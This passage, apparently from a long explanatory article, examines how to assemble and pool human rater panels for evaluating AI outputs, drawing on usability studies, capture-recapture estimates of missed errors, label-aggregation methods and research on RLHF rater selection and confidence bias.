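| 7. Callers must press # when it isn't needed | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| 8. System reads back the account number, not the account's name | 6% | 26% | 64% |
| 9. Menu gives each number before its option | 3% | 11% | 71% |
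| 16. "Press" and "enter" mean the same thing | 0% | 32% | 57% |
| Average for all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |

The regular specialists resemble methodologists, because they know design principles that apply to any product. The double specialists are both methodologists and domain specialists. Nobody in the experiment had only subject knowledge, as a telephone engineer with no usability training might. The results therefore show what subject knowledge adds to usability training, but not how well a domain specialist without that training would do.

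Problem 9 illustrates what knowledge of telephone systems adds. A caller who hears "Enter one for account information" has to remember the number before knowing whether they want the option. The order hardly matters on a screen, where the user can look back, so a specialist who had worked mainly with screens had little reason to notice the problem. Double specialists outdid regular ones by 30 percentage points or more on five problems, all of which concerned the telephone or the difference between listening and reading. The two groups did about equally well on many of the others. This suggests that the double specialists did better because they knew telephone systems, not because they were better evaluators in general.

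Nielsen initially overlooked six of the 16 problems, including problems 7 and 9, and added them to the list after reading the evaluators' reports. Others may still be missing, so the true detection rates are probably a little lower.

### A fourth specialist or a different one?

If three regular specialists work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports problem 9 is $1 - 0.89^3$, or about 30%. Averaging this chance over all the problems gives the share of problems the panel is expected to find. The table gives that share for other panels, using Nielsen's rates.

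| Panel | Problem 5 | Problem 7 | Problem 8 | Problem 9 | All 16 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regular specialists | 72% | 54% | 45% | 21% | 61% |
| Two regular, one novice | 75% | 55% | 49% | 23% | 65% |
| Three regular | 85% | 69% | 59% | 30% | 72% |
| Four regular | 92% | 79% | 70% | 37% | 80% |
| Two regular, one double | 84% | 87% | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Three double | 81% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 88% |

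Adding a fourth regular specialist to a panel of three raises the share of problems found from 72% to 80%. Replacing one of the three with a double specialist instead raises it to 82%. The difference between 80% and 82% is too small to mean much with so few evaluators in each group, but the mixed panel does at least as well with one fewer rater.

More than half of the gain from the replacement comes from problems 7, 8 and 9. Most regular specialists miss these problems, so a fourth one helps much less with them. The replacement makes the panel very slightly less likely to find problem 5. An obscure name for an account is as confusing on a screen as on the telephone, so knowing about telephones doesn't help anyone notice it.

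These figures are better evidence for choosing the right raters than for variety. A panel of two regular specialists and a novice is as mixed as one with a double specialist, but it finds only 65% of the problems, fewer than three regular specialists find. The novices did no better than the regular specialists on any of the 16 problems, so they had little new to contribute. In this they differed from the inspectors with unrelated degrees in Carver's experiments. Three double specialists would find 88%, more than any mixture in the table. If double specialists were as cheap and easy to find as regular ones, there would be no reason to mix the two.

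Double specialists are usually scarcer, though, and the first one on a panel makes the most difference. Replacing one of three regular specialists with a double specialist adds about nine percentage points, replacing the second adds four, and replacing the third adds two. An organisation with three panels and three double specialists should therefore put one on each panel, if the panels do similar work.

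Extra people can make up for lower expertise, but it may take many of them. Nielsen found that it took 14 novices to find more than 75% of the problems, while three regular specialists found 74% and two double specialists found 81%. None of the 31 novices reported problem 16, so a larger group of novices probably would not have found it either.

Nielsen's figure of 74% for three regular specialists is slightly higher than the table's 72% because Nielsen drew each group from 19 people without repeating anyone. The close match doesn't show that evaluators miss problems independently, because averaging over many random groups separates colleagues who may share habits and so hides any tendency for them to miss the same problems. The table's figures for mixed panels are also calculated, since the experiment didn't test any.

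### Why the average detection rate is misleading

Putting the average of 41% into the formula, instead of using the detection matrix, overestimates the share of problems a panel finds. For three regular specialists, it gives $1 - 0.59^3$, or nearly 80%, instead of 72%. The figure is too high because some problems are caught much more often than others, so many of the catches are repeats. Two or three members of the panel will usually report the late error message, but the extra reports don't help find the problem with the order of the menu, which all three will probably miss.

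Three reviewers from Schroter's trial, who each found about 30% of the major errors, would also find fewer between them than the 66% the formula predicts, because some of the errors were much easier to notice than others. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the less a panel of similar raters gains from each new member. A developer who has measured only an average rate should treat the formula's result as an upper limit, unless the raters are known to have different strengths.

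### How shared training leads to shared misses

Even a separate detection rate for each error can mislead if the panel's members trained in the same place. For example, half of all pharmacists might have studied a particular drug interaction on a course. If pharmacists who took the course report the interaction 90% of the time and the others report it 10% of the time, the average rate is 50%. At least one of two pharmacists chosen at random from the whole profession will then report it 75% of the time, as the formula predicts.

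But suppose that the developer hires two colleagues from one hospital, where either everyone took the course or nobody did. The chance that at least one of them finds the interaction is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.59$$

A third colleague raises the chance of finding the error only to 64%. Three pharmacists chosen at random would find it 88% of the time, and two pharmacists, only one of whom took the course, would find it 91% of the time. The developer could therefore improve the panel by hiring pharmacists who trained in different places, without adding another profession.

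For two raters who each miss an error with probability $q$, the effect of shared misses is

$$P(\text{at least one finds it}) = 1 - \left[q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If $\rho$ is 0, this is the same as the formula for independent raters. If $\rho$ is 1, the second rater adds nothing. In the hospital example, $q$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.64.

To measure how correlated two raters' errors are, a developer can take items with known answers and compare the number both raters get wrong with the number expected by chance. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) contains the figures for such a comparison. A pair of specially trained AI models and the majority of a group of 48 experts judged 89 research pitches in management. The models misjudged 33 and the expert majority misjudged 52. If their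 errors were independent, both would misjudge $33 \times 52 / 89$, or roughly 19, of the same pitches. The actual number was 20, so their errors were almost uncorrelated.

At least one side was right about 78% of the pitches, compared with 63% for the models alone. But reaching 78% would have required knowing which side to believe whenever they disagreed. Reports of errors are often easier to settle. If a statistician points out that a study has no comparison group, a pharmacist who overlooked this can check the study and confirm it.

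A panel made up only of AI models may be more like the colleagues from one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares how experts and language models described the limitations of papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. A panel of several models would therefore have found fewer distinct limitations than its size suggests, even if the models overlapped because they all named the most important ones.

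People with the same training can miss different errors. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which the average evaluator found between 20% and 51% of the known problems. Some of the weakest evaluators found problems that most people missed, and some of the best overlooked easy ones, so a panel could find more than its best member did. Groups of three to five did fairly well.

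It was also hard to predict who the best evaluators would be. In two of the experiments, the same 34 students assessed two similar telephone systems, and their success with one explained only a third of the variation in their success with the other. Nielsen and Molich call this relationship very weak, which slightly understates a correlation of 0.57. Still, much of the remaining variation could be luck, so a second rater of the same kind might find something new.

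### Low overlap is not proof of different strengths

Two raters who mark different errors in the same text sometimes complement each other, but their marks may also differ because each rater missed most of the errors or because many of the marks are wrong.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Crowd workers marked any passage that contradicted the description, added something it did not mention, or used its information out of context. Two annotators marked each text, so the researchers could compare two complete sets of marks.

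The F1 score measures the overlap between two sets of marks by combining the share of each set that matches the other. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For hotels with longer descriptions, F1 was 0.34 when any overlap between two marks counted as a match, and 0.20 when the annotators also had to name the same type of error. For shorter descriptions, the scores were 0.28 and 0.11.

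Chance alone could produce scores this low, just as it could make two *BMJ* reviewers report different errors. If each annotator independently finds 30% of the errors, with no false alarms, and all the errors are equally hard to find, the F1 between two annotators will be about 0.30. Adding a third person of the same kind would then be a good way to find more errors.

Only 24% of the hotel annotators passed both attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views of the Hudson River. Experts from the travel company checked 60 of the errors the annotators had marked and found that 32 were not real errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error.

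False alarms can hide substantial agreement about real errors. Suppose two raters each mark 20 passages, of which ten are real errors and ten are false alarms. If they share seven of the real errors and none of the false alarms, their F1 is only 0.35, although each found 70% of the real errors that the other found. A developer should therefore check how many of a sample of the marks are real errors before concluding that the raters have different strengths.

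### Can diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page made a well-known mathematical argument for choosing a varied group over a group of top performers. They reported that a team of randomly selected problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. They reasoned that the best individuals in a large pool tend to be similar, and that this similarity outweighs their greater ability.

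Grim, Singer and colleagues explain the model and repeat the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Problem solvers look for a high point on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Each solver is a set of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. This solver checks the point four steps ahead and moves there if it's higher, then does the same with 12 steps and with 5, and repeats the cycle until none of its numbers leads to a higher point. The next member of the group starts from there, and they take turns until no member can find a higher point.

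Across 1,000 random circles, groups of nine random problem solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. The random groups had more ways to continue when they got stuck because their members used more of the 12 numbers. In one example, the nine best problem solvers all used 4 and 12, and together they used only five different numbers, while nine random ones would use about 11 on average.

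Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that it is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that all the problem solvers together always find the best solution, that the best solver alone sometimes fails, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. The theorem then compares a random group large enough to include every type of solver with a "best" group made up entirely of copies of the best type. The random group is bound to win, but this has little to do with hiring, because employers choose between people, not unlimited copies of them.

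Thompson argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, because groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues disagree. Hong and Page's measure compares the order of the numbers as well as the numbers, so a group can score highly without using many different numbers. Groups that Grim's team chose to cover as many numbers as possible clearly beat the random groups. The benefit comes from coverage, and random selection is one way to get it.

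Grim's team also cites two replies to Thompson. Page showed in 2015 that one of the objections is easy to avoid, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that the others do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. But Grim and colleagues do not think the simulation is an argument against experts. On a completely random circle, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" problem solvers are just lucky. When the team made neighbouring heights more alike, the same problem solvers did well consistently, as real experts do. Groups of the best individuals then usually won, although their advantage was small and disappeared when there were many more methods to choose from.

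Other researchers are more doubtful that the model can answer the question. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that diversity may sometimes win, but that the models don't reliably predict when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases but defends the idea of "baton-passing", in which one person makes progress from where another got stuck.

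The idea of coverage applies well to error detection. Choosing the three raters with the highest individual scores could easily produce a panel whose members all miss the same errors. Raters do not need to take turns, because each can search the whole answer and add to a common list.

The theorem's guarantee does not apply to rating panels. It assumes that for any solution short of the best one, at least one member of the group can improve on it. For a panel, this would mean that every error has at least one rater who can find it. But a panel of statisticians and generalists may have nobody who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, in which case it would miss that error despite its variety.

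Ability also matters more for rating panels than the famous result suggests. Grim's team found that experts did well when people who solved one problem were likely to solve the next, and pharmacists who recognise drug errors in one answer will probably recognise them in another. The team also found that the best performers have more of an advantage in smaller groups, and rating panels often have only three to five members. Nielsen's figures fit this, since three double specialists would beat any mixture of double and regular ones. A mixed panel has the advantage when each kind of rater is clearly better at finding some of the errors, as the pharmacist and the statistician are in the ibuprofen example.

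### Estimating how many errors nobody found

The calculations so far have relied on a known list of errors, which a developer does not have for real outputs. But the overlap between the errors two raters find can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch another sample and count how many are marked.

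Suppose that one rater finds 12 errors in a set of answers and another finds 10, and that 8 of these are the same. The second rater found 8 of the first rater's 12, or two thirds. If that is a fair estimate of the second rater's detection rate, then their 10 errors are two thirds of the total, which must be about 15. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that the two raters found and $m$ is the number they share. Between them, the raters found $12 + 10 - 8 = 14$ different errors, so about one error remains.

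This estimate works only if the 12 errors that the first rater found are no easier for the second rater to find than the others. If both raters are statisticians and the answers also contain five pharmacological errors that neither can recognise, the true total is 20. The estimate is still 15, because errors that both raters are certain to miss don't change any of the numbers in the formula. The panel therefore seems to have found a larger share of the errors than it has.

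Milder differences in difficulty have the same effect. If there are ten easy errors that both raters always find and ten hard ones that each rater finds 20% of the time, each rater finds 12 errors on average, and both find about 10.4 of the same errors. This gives an estimated total of roughly 14 errors, when the true total is 20.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) used inspections by professionals at NASA of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers applied six versions of the method to every possible team of a given size and compared the estimates with the known number of defects.

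Most of the estimates were too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Briand's team recommends the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1$$

where $k$ is the number of raters, $D$ is the number of different errors they found, and $f_1$ is the number that only one of them found. If four raters find 20 errors, 8 of which only one person noticed, the estimate is 26. The logic is that many single finds suggest that there are more errors of the same kind that nobody happened to notice.

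With three inspectors, the jackknife estimate was still typically 27% too low, but it was better with four or five. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most studies in the field also recommended the jackknife. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours a different group of methods, based on "sample coverage", and finds that they need the fewest inspectors. No method can count errors that no one on the panel can recognise.

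By contrast, a mixed panel tends to make the estimate too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialise in different types of defect have fewer finds in common, and a small overlap raises the estimate. In the comparison of experts and models on cancer papers, the human evaluator found four errors in how results were presented. GPT-5 found one of these and three others. The formula gives $4 \times 4 / 1 = 16$ errors, although only seven are known. One shared find is too few for a reliable estimate, but even with more data, a pharmacist and a statistician would tend to produce too high a figure. If they had no finds in common, the formula would require dividing by zero.

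False alarms also inflate the estimate. For the two annotators with 20 marks each and seven in common, the formula gives about 57 errors. Removing the false alarms lowers the estimate to 14. A developer should check which marks are real errors before using the formula, and either compare raters of the same kind or make a separate estimate for each type of error.

Planted errors can reveal blind spots that capture-recapture misses. If a panel finds 15 of 20 planted errors, its detection rate is about 75%, so finding 30 real errors would suggest that there are about 40 in total. It is better to calculate this rate separately for each type of error. Two statisticians might find nearly all the planted inference errors but none of the planted omissions about drug safety. Their close agreement on everything else would then not be reassuring, and the developer would know to add a pharmacist.

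A handful of planted errors of each type is too few to show whether a panel can catch that type. A panel that finds 45% of omissions would still miss all of five planted ones about one time in 20. If a panel misses all 20 planted omissions in a larger test, its true detection rate for omissions is probably below 14%.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Briand's team cites the objection that artificial software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, a panel's detection rate would look too high and the number of remaining errors too low. The NASA documents had less of this problem because their defects were real mistakes from earlier work that the experimenters had put back. Developers could do the same with errors that users or outside experts found in earlier model outputs, especially ones the original panel missed.

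Experts can also miss many planted errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in some of these assessments and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct assessments. If they caught real errors at the same rate, they would miss about 15 for every 12 they caught.

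## What becomes of one rater's catch when ratings are pooled and used for training?

An error that one rater finds can still get lost when a developer has to combine several verdicts on the same answer into one. The developer often uses the result as training data, where nobody reads the rater's explanation. Adding a specialist to a panel is only worth the money if the specialist's reports still affect the result.

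### Pooling five verdicts

Suppose a pharmacist and four generalists independently rate answers about medicines. The pharmacist reports a missing warning about a drug interaction 70% of the time, and each generalist reports it 10% of the time. Each rater also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound answers.

If the developer acts on any report, the at-least-one formula gives the panel an 80% chance of catching the error. A majority vote needs three reports out of five. Either the pharmacist and at least two generalists have to notice the error, or at least three generalists have to notice it when the pharmacist doesn't:

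$$0.7 \times 0.0523 + 0.3 \times 0.0037 \approx 0.038$$

The table compares these rules with two others. The last two columns assume 1,000 answers, of which 100 lack the warning.

| Rule | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Real errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one report | 80% | 23% | 80 | 204 |
| At least two reports | 26% | 2% | 26 | 20 |
| Majority vote | 4% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 |
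| Pharmacist alone | 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 |

The majority vote catches fewer of these errors than the pharmacist, or even a single generalist, would alone. It works much better when most of the panel can recognise the error. Five pharmacists who each catch such an error 70% of the time would catch it 84% of the time by majority vote, and would still flag only 0.1% of sound answers.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains the difference. When voters judge independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less likely if the reverse is true. The generalists are usually right about sound answers, but each misjudges 90% of the answers that lack the warning.

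Averaging scores can hide the pharmacist's report too. If the pharmacist gives an answer 1 out of 5 and four generalists give it 5, it averages 4.2. A safe but slightly clumsy answer that gets 4 from everyone averages 4.0, so the dangerous answer ranks higher.

Of the 284 flagged answers, 204 are sound, so a developer who acted on every report would usually be acting on a false alarm. If raters explain their verdicts, the pharmacist can check the complaints about drugs before the developer accepts them. The pharmacist can't do this if raters only record which answer they prefer.

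### Weighting raters by how reliable they seem

A developer who knew each rater's detection rate and false alarm rate could do better than count votes. If rater $i$ has detection rate $d_i$ and false alarm rate $f_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_{\text{reports}} \frac{d_i}{f_i} \times \prod_{\text{silences}} \frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

If a tenth of the answers lack the warning, the odds that a given answer lacks it are 1 to 9 before any rater reports. A report from the pharmacist multiplies those odds by 14, while each generalist's silence multiplies them by only 0.95, because generalists usually say nothing whether or not the warning is missing. A lone report is therefore right about 56% of the time if it comes from the pharmacist and about 6% of the time if it comes from a generalist, but a majority vote treats the two the same.

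In practice nobody knows these rates in advance. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating them from the ratings alone. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) compare it with newer methods. Dawid and Skene's method usually begins by provisionally treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each verdict is to be right, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

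Starting from the majority's judgment is a problem for a lone specialist. In the example above, the pharmacist flags about 115 of the 1,000 answers and the majority flags only about five, so nearly all of the pharmacist's reports look like false alarms. The pharmacist's false alarm rate looks like 11% when it is really 5%, and the generalists seem twice as careful. With these first-round rates, the method would estimate that a report from the pharmacist alone has well under a 1% chance of being right.

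Later rounds may correct the mistake if the generalists' rare catches match the pharmacist's often enough. But if the generalists never recognise the error, their ratings contain no information about it. A pharmacist who reports errors that nobody else can see then looks statistically the same as someone who flags answers at random. More ratings from the same panel would not help, so the developer would need something from outside the panel, such as planted errors or another pharmacist.

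Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated a similar panel, in which three artificial raters answered every multiple-choice question in a training set. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. They then trained a small language model on the pooled labels and tested it on new questions. They also tried the methods on real crowd workers' labels for Wikipedia comments. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on three of the tasks.

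| Pooling method | Science questions, one good simulated rater of three | Personal attacks, real crowd | Toxic comments, real crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels, equal weight | 44.9% | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| Majority vote | 43.0% | 84.9% | 66.6% |
| Dawid and Skene | 19.4% | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| REALM | 56.6% | 93.5% | 73.1% |

When two bad raters outnumbered one good one, Dawid and Skene's method produced a model that was right less than 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The simulation was harsh, because the two bad raters also did worse than guessing. Real generalists seldom do that badly overall, though they can on questions where the wrong answer sounds right. With the real crowds, the method beat majority voting on both tasks. Estimating reliability is therefore useful for spotting careless raters, but risky when one rater knows something the others don't. The Wikipedia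 results probably exaggerate the benefit, since the team chose only the crowd workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels.

REALM itself estimates reliability while it trains the language model. It treats a label from rater $i$ as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label}) = \beta_i\, P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

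Training adjusts the model and each rater's $\beta_i$ together, so raters whose labels fit what the model is learning gain influence. This can keep a lone expert from being outvoted, probably because the language model already contains some information about the questions, which acts like an extra rater's label. If the model misses the same errors as the generalists, training could just as easily give them more influence instead.

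A single reliability figure per rater works poorly for a mixed panel, because a statistician may be excellent on study design and useless on drug interactions. Ghiasvand and colleagues therefore tested a version that gives each rater a separate figure for each of three tasks, much like a detection matrix. When each simulated rater was good at only one task, their largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.9% when all labels had equal weight and 64.8% when it was trained on the correct answers. The method requires each question to be labelled by task, so a developer would first have to sort outputs by the kind of error they might contain. It also works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, and the largest model tested had just 780 million parameters.

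Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, work with preferences, which are closer to the data in RLHF. Their method learns a reward function $R$ and a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$, and models the probability that the rater prefers option $a$ to option $b$ as

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(a)-R(b))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A rater whose choices fit the reward gets a positive trust value, one who chooses at random gets a value near zero, and one who reliably chooses the worse option gets a negative value, which reverses their choices.

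The formula gives the same probabilities if every reward and every trust value changes sign, so the data cannot show whether the majority or the minority has its preferences backwards. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most raters are reliable. In synthetic tests where this was true, the method chose the right direction about 99% of the time. But if four generalists consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, the method could learn to ignore the pharmacist's choices or even reverse them. The team tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot, not on language models.

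### What happens to findings in a meeting

A developer could have the raters discuss their ratings instead of combining them with a formula. The pharmacist could then explain the warning to the others, and someone might notice a new error during the discussion. Raters could also talk each other out of real findings. Software engineers have measured both effects, because many companies hold a meeting after inspectors have read a document or piece of code alone.

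In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Toman and colleagues studied a project at AT&T in the mid-1990s. Eleven experienced developers took turns inspecting new code in randomly assigned teams. The interim results cover 34 of 64 planned inspections. On average, teams discovered 33% of their defects during the meeting. About 25% of the issues reviewers had written down beforehand did not appear on the meeting's list.

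Discussion may not account for all of the new finds. In each meeting, one person paraphrased the code line by line, and this second reading alone might have turned up some of the same defects. It is also unclear how many real defects the teams lost, because the interim results don't separate them from the other issues dropped. Only 15% of the issues that reviewers noted beforehand were defects that affected how the software worked, and many of the others were matters of style, so much of what the meetings dropped may have been worthless.

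Other studies are less favourable to meetings. Porter and colleagues cite Votta's study of 50 design inspections, in which only about 5% of defects were first raised in the meeting. They also cite an experiment with graduate students in which meetings added about as few defects, and the real defects lost cancelled out those gains. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports a similar result for 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. The lists that team members had made alone, when combined, contained significantly more defects of every class than the team's final list. However, teams that put more effort into the meeting gained more from it.

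None of these studies involved AI outputs. A combined list also keeps everyone's false alarms, which a meeting can remove. Still, meetings seem better for checking findings than for making them. The two researchers in Nahum's study settled most of their disagreements by talking, but they were equally familiar with the task. On a mixed panel, four physicians who know that a drug works may see little point in a statistician's complaint about the comparison group. A sensible precaution is to keep each rater's original list, let the discussion add to it, and remove a report only when someone can explain why it is wrong.

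Splitting a panel may help too. In Porter and colleagues' interim data, two separate pairs of reviewers found more defects than one team of four, but the comparison is based on only nine inspections.

### How RLHF projects have chosen raters

Some catches never enter the pooled ratings because the developer has already turned away the people who would have made them. Coyne contrasts two influential projects from 2022, one of which is InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. Ouyang et al. tested applicants for that project partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The researchers also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They openly said they aimed to match the model to their own preferences.

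This works well if the researchers can judge the answers themselves. But suppose that on a fifth of the test items, they prefer an answer with a drug error they haven't noticed. A pharmacist who disagrees with them on all of these items and agrees on 90% of the rest will score 72%, just below the cutoff, because the pharmacist's most useful verdicts are counted as mistakes.

At Anthropic, Bai et al. chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement, and banned a small number whose work was very poor. Raters could decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The team hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A pharmacist whose ratings differed from everyone else's could therefore have stayed on the project. But a crowd chosen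 for good conversation may include very few pharmacists, and pooling its ratings doesn't help with facts that hardly anyone in it knows.

More recently, Wang and colleagues chose raters for NVIDIA's dataset by subject knowledge and removed outlying ratings. This filtering can discard the rating of someone who misread the question, but also that of someone who noticed something the others missed. On a panel chosen for subject knowledge, a rater who recognised a flawed study design could easily be the outlier.

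It is unclear how typical this is. Ghiasvand and colleagues state that most training projects pool labels by majority vote or simple averaging, but the papers they cite for this date from 1979 and 2010. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none. For a given commercial model, outsiders usually can't tell whether a specialist's objection would have counted more than another rater's.

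### When the majority should win

Majority voting can be appropriate even when it overrules a specialist, depending on whether the raters are supplying evidence or, in Coyne's terms, exercising authority as representatives of the public. A pharmacist can be right about a question of fact however many generalists disagree. But when reasonable people differ and no fact settles the question, the pharmacist should have one vote like everyone else.

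In the ibuprofen example, whether the drug raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin is a matter of fact, so outvoting the pharmacist on it is a mistake unless someone on the panel has a good reason to think the pharmacist is wrong. But a pharmacy degree doesn't give the pharmacist any special right to decide how much risk a patient should accept for less pain. A developer who asks raters only which answer is better will get judgments on both questions mixed together, and can't tell which one a vote has settled.

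Coyne therefore recommends asking about different qualities separately, and choosing and pooling raters differently for each. For example, if the question is whether people find a word offensive, the developer should record the share who do, because a majority verdict loses that information. Early work at DeepMind by Glaese et al. moved toward this by asking raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. A catch under one rule then has its own label, and raters who like the answer's style can't cancel it out.

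Another option is to keep each rater's view and decide later whose should count. In "jury learning", which Gordon et al. proposed in 2022, a model learns to predict each rater's verdict separately. The developer then chooses which groups to put on the jury and in what proportion. Coyne classes this as an authority approach, because it is meant to choose whose values prevail on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Jury learning could also keep generalists from outvoting a pharmacist on questions of fact, if the training data contain enough of the pharmacist's verdicts.

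Even with separate ratings, somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, because a model can write an answer that is accurate but rude, or friendly but wrong. Coyne accepts this, but points out that a single overall rating also contains a hidden weighting. An explicit weighting is better because the developer can decide that no amount of friendliness makes up for a missing bleeding warning.

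Outvoting the pharmacist is usually a mistake, even if the developers say they only want raters to copy their own judgement, as Ouyang's team did. The developers presumably prefer true answers to false ones, so a rater who knows more about medicine than they do serves their aims better than one who repeats their errors.

### What a preference score leaves out

Even a panel that can recognise a factual error may give it little weight. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to mark ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group scored the same 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score.

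Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information given in the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that the study could hardly have detected an effect.

The small effect of factual errors could mean that raters notice false statements but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. The crowd workers who marked the errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa) than about refusals (0.94), which suggests that some of their marks were wrong. That would make the estimated effect smaller than the true one. Training on the score will not teach a model to avoid false statements if raters either miss or forgive them.

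Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. To test raters' attention, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored the irrelevant answer lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then found more fault with its details.

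Hosking and colleagues next varied the tone by instructing models to answer either very authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the errors without seeing these instructions, and the three researchers marked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error themselves. The crowd reported fewer factual errors overall than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

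The crowd even reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd seems to have marked honest answers down for sounding hesitant, as well as missing errors in answers that sounded confident.

The researchers knew what they were testing and were not specialists in the subjects of the texts, so their marks are an imperfect standard. They also compared overall error rates and did not match individual errors, so the crowd's misses and false alarms could partly cancel out. But neither problem easily explains why the gap changed with the tone of the answer. Specialists may well be less easily swayed, since a pharmacist knows that ibuprofen blocks COX-1 however confidently someone denies it, but the study did not test this.

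Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence itself. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, as one would expect if training had reinforced the raters' preference for confident answers. But it was only one model, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

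### Selection towards errors the panel misses

Training on a panel's verdicts changes which errors remain. Suppose that out of 100 answers from a model, 20 contain a wrong sum, another 20 omit a drug warning, and the other 60 are sound. The panel catches 80% of the wrong sums and 20% of the omissions, so it accepts 4 answers with a wrong sum, 16 with an omission and all 60 sound ones. Wrong sums now make up 5% of the accepted answers, and omissions still make up 20%.

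The panel has reduced the overall error rate from 40% to 25%, but omissions, which were at first as common as wrong sums, are now four times as common. If the developer trains the next model to imitate the accepted answers, the model will learn to add up much better but will continue to leave out warnings. Anyone who measures progress with the same panel will also overestimate it, because most of the remaining errors are of a kind the panel tends to miss.

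In general, if error $j$ appears in a share $s_j$ of the answers and the panel catches it with probability $d_j$, its share among accepted answers is

$$s_j' = \frac{s_j\,(1-d_j)}{1-\sum_i s_i d_i}$$

The denominator is the share of all answers that the panel accepts, so an error becomes more common among accepted answers if the panel catches it less often than it rejects answers in general. In this example, the panel rejects 20% of all answers and catches 20% of the omissions, so the omissions' share doesn't change. If it caught none of them, their share would rise to about 24%. A pharmacist who raised the detection rate for omissions to 80% would bring both errors down to about 6% each.

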